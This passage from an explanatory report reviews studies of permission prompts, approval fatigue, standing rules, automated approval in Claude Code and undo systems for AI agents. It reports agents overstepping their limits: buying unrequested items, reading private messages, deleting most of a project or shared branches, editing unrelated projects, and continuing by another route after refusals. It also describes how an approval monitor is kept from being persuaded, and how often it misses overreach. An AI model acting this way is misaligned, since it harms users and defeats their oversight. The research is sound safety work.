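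Approving a plan does not cover every change that follows, because agents often depart from their plans. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end, by which point an early mistake can force a restart.

### Rules that users set in advance

Users could avoid answering the same question repeatedly by deciding once what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and tidying up. The assistant attempted the same 18 actions for everyone. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other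 seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

Yan compared three arrangements:

- With per-action approval, participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review, the model Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action beforehand. It let eight run and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones.
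- With standing rules, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
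| Unrequested actions approved, when the participant saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the mix and order of actions, the share of overreach that participants blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the better-protected groups were not simply rejecting everything.

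#### Why "ask" settled nothing

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent tries to act. The 35 participants faced 245 unrequested actions in total. Their rules blocked 31, let 15 run and turned the other 199 into prompts. Participants approved 133 of those prompts, so 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran had a user's explicit approval.

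Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the unrequested lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport, which the task required. No task required reading private information, so a "never" rule there would have blocked only unrequested actions. But participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

People were also more permissive at the prompt than they had expected. Before the simulated day, they said how the assistant should handle examples of each kind of action. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" to an example later saw a prompt for a matching unrequested action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

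People who had chosen "never" didn't see the prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. This can't explain the whole difference. At the 40.3% approval rate of the per-action group, participants would have wanted about 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 had been among the 199 prompts, participants would have approved only 50% of the prompts, but they approved 66.8%. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's data can't show this. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

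#### How far the results apply

An approved action was not necessarily a mistake. Of the participants asked to approve each action individually, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the call. Excluding that action lowers the approval rates at prompts to 32% for this group and 61% for the group with standing rules, so the gap between the groups remains.

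The study simulated one day, took about 11 minutes, and put nobody's money or messages at risk. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended. Among the participants recruited earlier, only 16 had standing rules, but the differences were somewhat larger.

The prompts also described each unrequested action plainly, such as buying a lounge pass. A new liability cap inside an edit the user did request is probably much harder to spot.

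### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who have seen many approval requests to approve new ones without reading them. Anthropic tested this by having 1,053 paid testers answer permission prompts while they worked on coding tasks. The software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

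The decline is consistent with fatigue, but even the early testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue is only part of the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so the high rate is weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it looks.

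Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people don't always notice their own habits.

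Interviewees also complained that the prompts defeated the purpose of using an agent. One said that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another described approving requests while rushing to deliver work. Repeatedly approving one kind of action therefore doesn't show that a user wants the assistant to stop asking about it.

Many products offer an "always allow" button. In *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used it to make the prompts go away, and only three read prompts carefully. The button typically applies to a whole tool, so permission to search one folder may extend to every folder on the computer.

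Li and colleagues built a system that offers narrower permissions, such as for a single folder or recipient. Participants granted lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with this system, compared with 13.3% when the only lasting option covered the whole tool. This fits Yan's suggestion that people choose "ask" partly because the alternatives are too broad. The study was small, and it doesn't show how well people judged the requests that still reached them.

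Frequent prompts can also lead users to turn off protection altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. These numbers don't show how often such failures happen, because people are more likely to report dramatic ones and some of the reports describe a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone.

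Asking less often may not make people more careful. In Yan's study, participants with automated review saw the same seven unrequested actions as those with per-action approval and eight fewer harmless prompts, but approved slightly more of the unrequested actions. Fatigue may take longer than one short session to build up.

### What a prompt should show

In 31 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a decision. Prompts for coding agents usually show a command instead of its effect. Approving "python3 setup.py", for instance, means approving whatever the script does. Prompts can also include too much detail. When a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a long, multi-part command with its own error checks.

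*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens. In one scenario, the user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and some steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The file name and recipient look right, and only someone who knows where the contents came from can see the problem.

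Eighty volunteers, 20 for each screen, made 12 decisions each. Half the actions would have broken the user's instructions.

| The screen shows | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details as well, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
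| The same information, organized around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice scenario, the last screen told participants that the attachment contained data from the raw invoice rows. Most of the drop in approvals of forbidden actions came from adding information. Organizing that information around the action's effect lowered the share approved by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase, so it may not have helped. Participants also rejected slightly more legitimate actions as the screens became more informative.

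Real users would probably do worse with all four screens, because forbidden actions are much rarer in ordinary work and people have less reason to look for them.

A similar screen for the contract would show the request to fix a typo in clause 7 directly above the diff, with a warning that the liability cap in clause 12 changes from $250,000 to $25,000. Software should produce that warning by comparing the two versions, because the assistant's description may be wrong. Hossain and colleagues likewise drew their screen's information from a record of the agent's actions rather than from the agent's account of them.

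Products should also make clear what a refusal covers. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from an agent. The agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limits. A single "deny" button can't distinguish "don't run this command" from "don't do this at all".

### When a prompt is worth the interruption

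A prompt saves time on average if it prevents more lost time than it takes up. Let p be the chance that a change is unwanted, r the chance that the user catches it at the prompt, and L the time it would cost if it went through. A prompt that takes t seconds is worthwhile when

p × r × L > t

In this constructed example, a change has a 5% chance of being unwanted, and repairing it would take 600 seconds. That is a little less than the agent time that correcting a false report took on average in Yang and colleagues' data. If the user catches 80% of unwanted changes, the prompt is worth

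0.05 × 0.8 × 600 = 24 seconds

If fatigue reduces the catch rate to 20%, a confirmation prompt saves only 6 seconds on average. A prompt that takes 10 seconds to answer therefore saves an alert user time overall but slows a tired one down. Ten seconds is realistic, since the 381 prompts triggered by "ask" rules in Yan's study took about 9 seconds each.

The result is more discouraging for rare but serious mistakes. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes 10 seconds. At the 17% catch rate that Anthropic found early in a session, prompting saves time overall only if the mistake would lose the user more than about 16 hours of work. At a 5% catch rate, the threshold rises to about 56 hours.

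A more informative prompt can justify its extra time if enough is at stake. The most effective screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took 17 seconds longer than the short description and caught 31 percentage points more of the forbidden actions. If 5% of changes are unwanted, it is the better choice once an unwanted change would cost more than about 18 minutes:

17 / (0.05 × 0.31) ≈ 1,100 seconds

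The formula leaves out the loss from rejecting good changes and the effort of returning to interrupted work, both of which make prompts less worthwhile. It also measures everything in time, which doesn't suit harms such as a lawsuit over a liability cap. It is mainly useful for showing that a prompt can be worthless even when the risk is real, if the user is unlikely to catch the mistake.

### Automated approval

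By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledged in March that this made it impossible to start a large task and walk away. It introduced auto mode, in which a separate model approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. In August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and in October the company announced the same change for most Claude apps.

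Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the first version decided:

1. Actions that only read or search went ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project also went ahead without a check, because the user can review them through version control.
3. A model checked everything else, such as commands and changes outside the project. It made a quick decision first, and looked more carefully at anything it was inclined to block.

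The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction to make changes. It also blocks actions that rely on too broad a reading of a vague request. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project), and it tried to delete branches from the shared server when the user may have meant only local copies.

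In Anthropic's tests, this version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user had allowed, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Anthropic showed dangerous commands to 1,053 testers, who blocked 13.6% of them. By August, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work could explain some of this gap.

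These results are about dangerous actions, not unwanted edits. Under the rules Anthropic described, auto mode would not have checked the new wording in clause 9 or the false cap in clause 12, because both are edits inside the project. Zhong and colleagues found that Codex, Cursor and OpenCode also let agents edit project files without asking by default in the versions they examined. The user still has to read the diff, and someone with a folder of contracts may not have the version control that this approach relies on.

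Permission to edit a file is also different from a request to change everything in it. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent broke no permission rule, yet the practitioner had not wanted the other changes. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

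### Making changes easy to undo

Undoing a change reduces L, the harm from a mistake, without relying on the user to catch the mistake in advance. But many products don't make undoing easy enough. Among the reports of harm where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 31% described damage that was easy to reverse, 29% described damage that took substantial effort to reverse, and 40% described permanent losses.

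Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent which files each command changed and lets the agent restore an earlier state. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, for example when a script for publishing a program deleted the source files. YoloFS still held those changes back, so a user could have rejected them, but no users took part, so the test doesn't show whether they would have.

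On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 approvals per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often. One review of the actual changes at the end can therefore replace many prompts about commands, but like any diff, it is easy to skim when it is long.

For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Users would not have to click to confirm every harmless action, but the countdown protects only those who are watching the screen. Neither a countdown nor an undo button can reverse the disclosure of a confidential file once someone has read it.

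### A checklist by reversibility and reach

How much the assistant should ask depends mainly on whether the user can reverse the action and whether it affects anyone else.

| | Affects only the user's own files | Affects other people, money or shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Act, keep the earlier version, and show one diff at the end | Show the exact change and who will see it, and ask once |
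| Hard to reverse | Make a copy first. If that is impossible, say what would be lost and ask | Ask every time, with the full details, and don't offer "always allow" |

Before choosing a confirmation step, someone who builds or sets up an assistant can check the following:

- **The request.** If a missing detail would change the result, the assistant should ask about it before starting.
- **The way back.** Restore an earlier version once as a test, including any files outside the project. An undo button that nobody has tried is not a good reason to skip a prompt.
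- **The content of the prompt.** It should show the effect of the action next to the original request. In a document, changes to amounts, dates, names and conditions should come first.
- **The number of prompts.** Combine routine changes into one review, and save interruptions for actions that are hard to reverse. Plant a few harmless but obvious errors to find out whether users still catch them.
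- **The scope of lasting permissions.** Limit them to a folder, a recipient or an amount, and let users see and withdraw them.
- **The moment when a change becomes final.** The liability cap is easy to correct until someone sends or signs the contract. The last confirmation before that point should compare the contract with the version the user started from, so that it shows every change and not just the latest ones.
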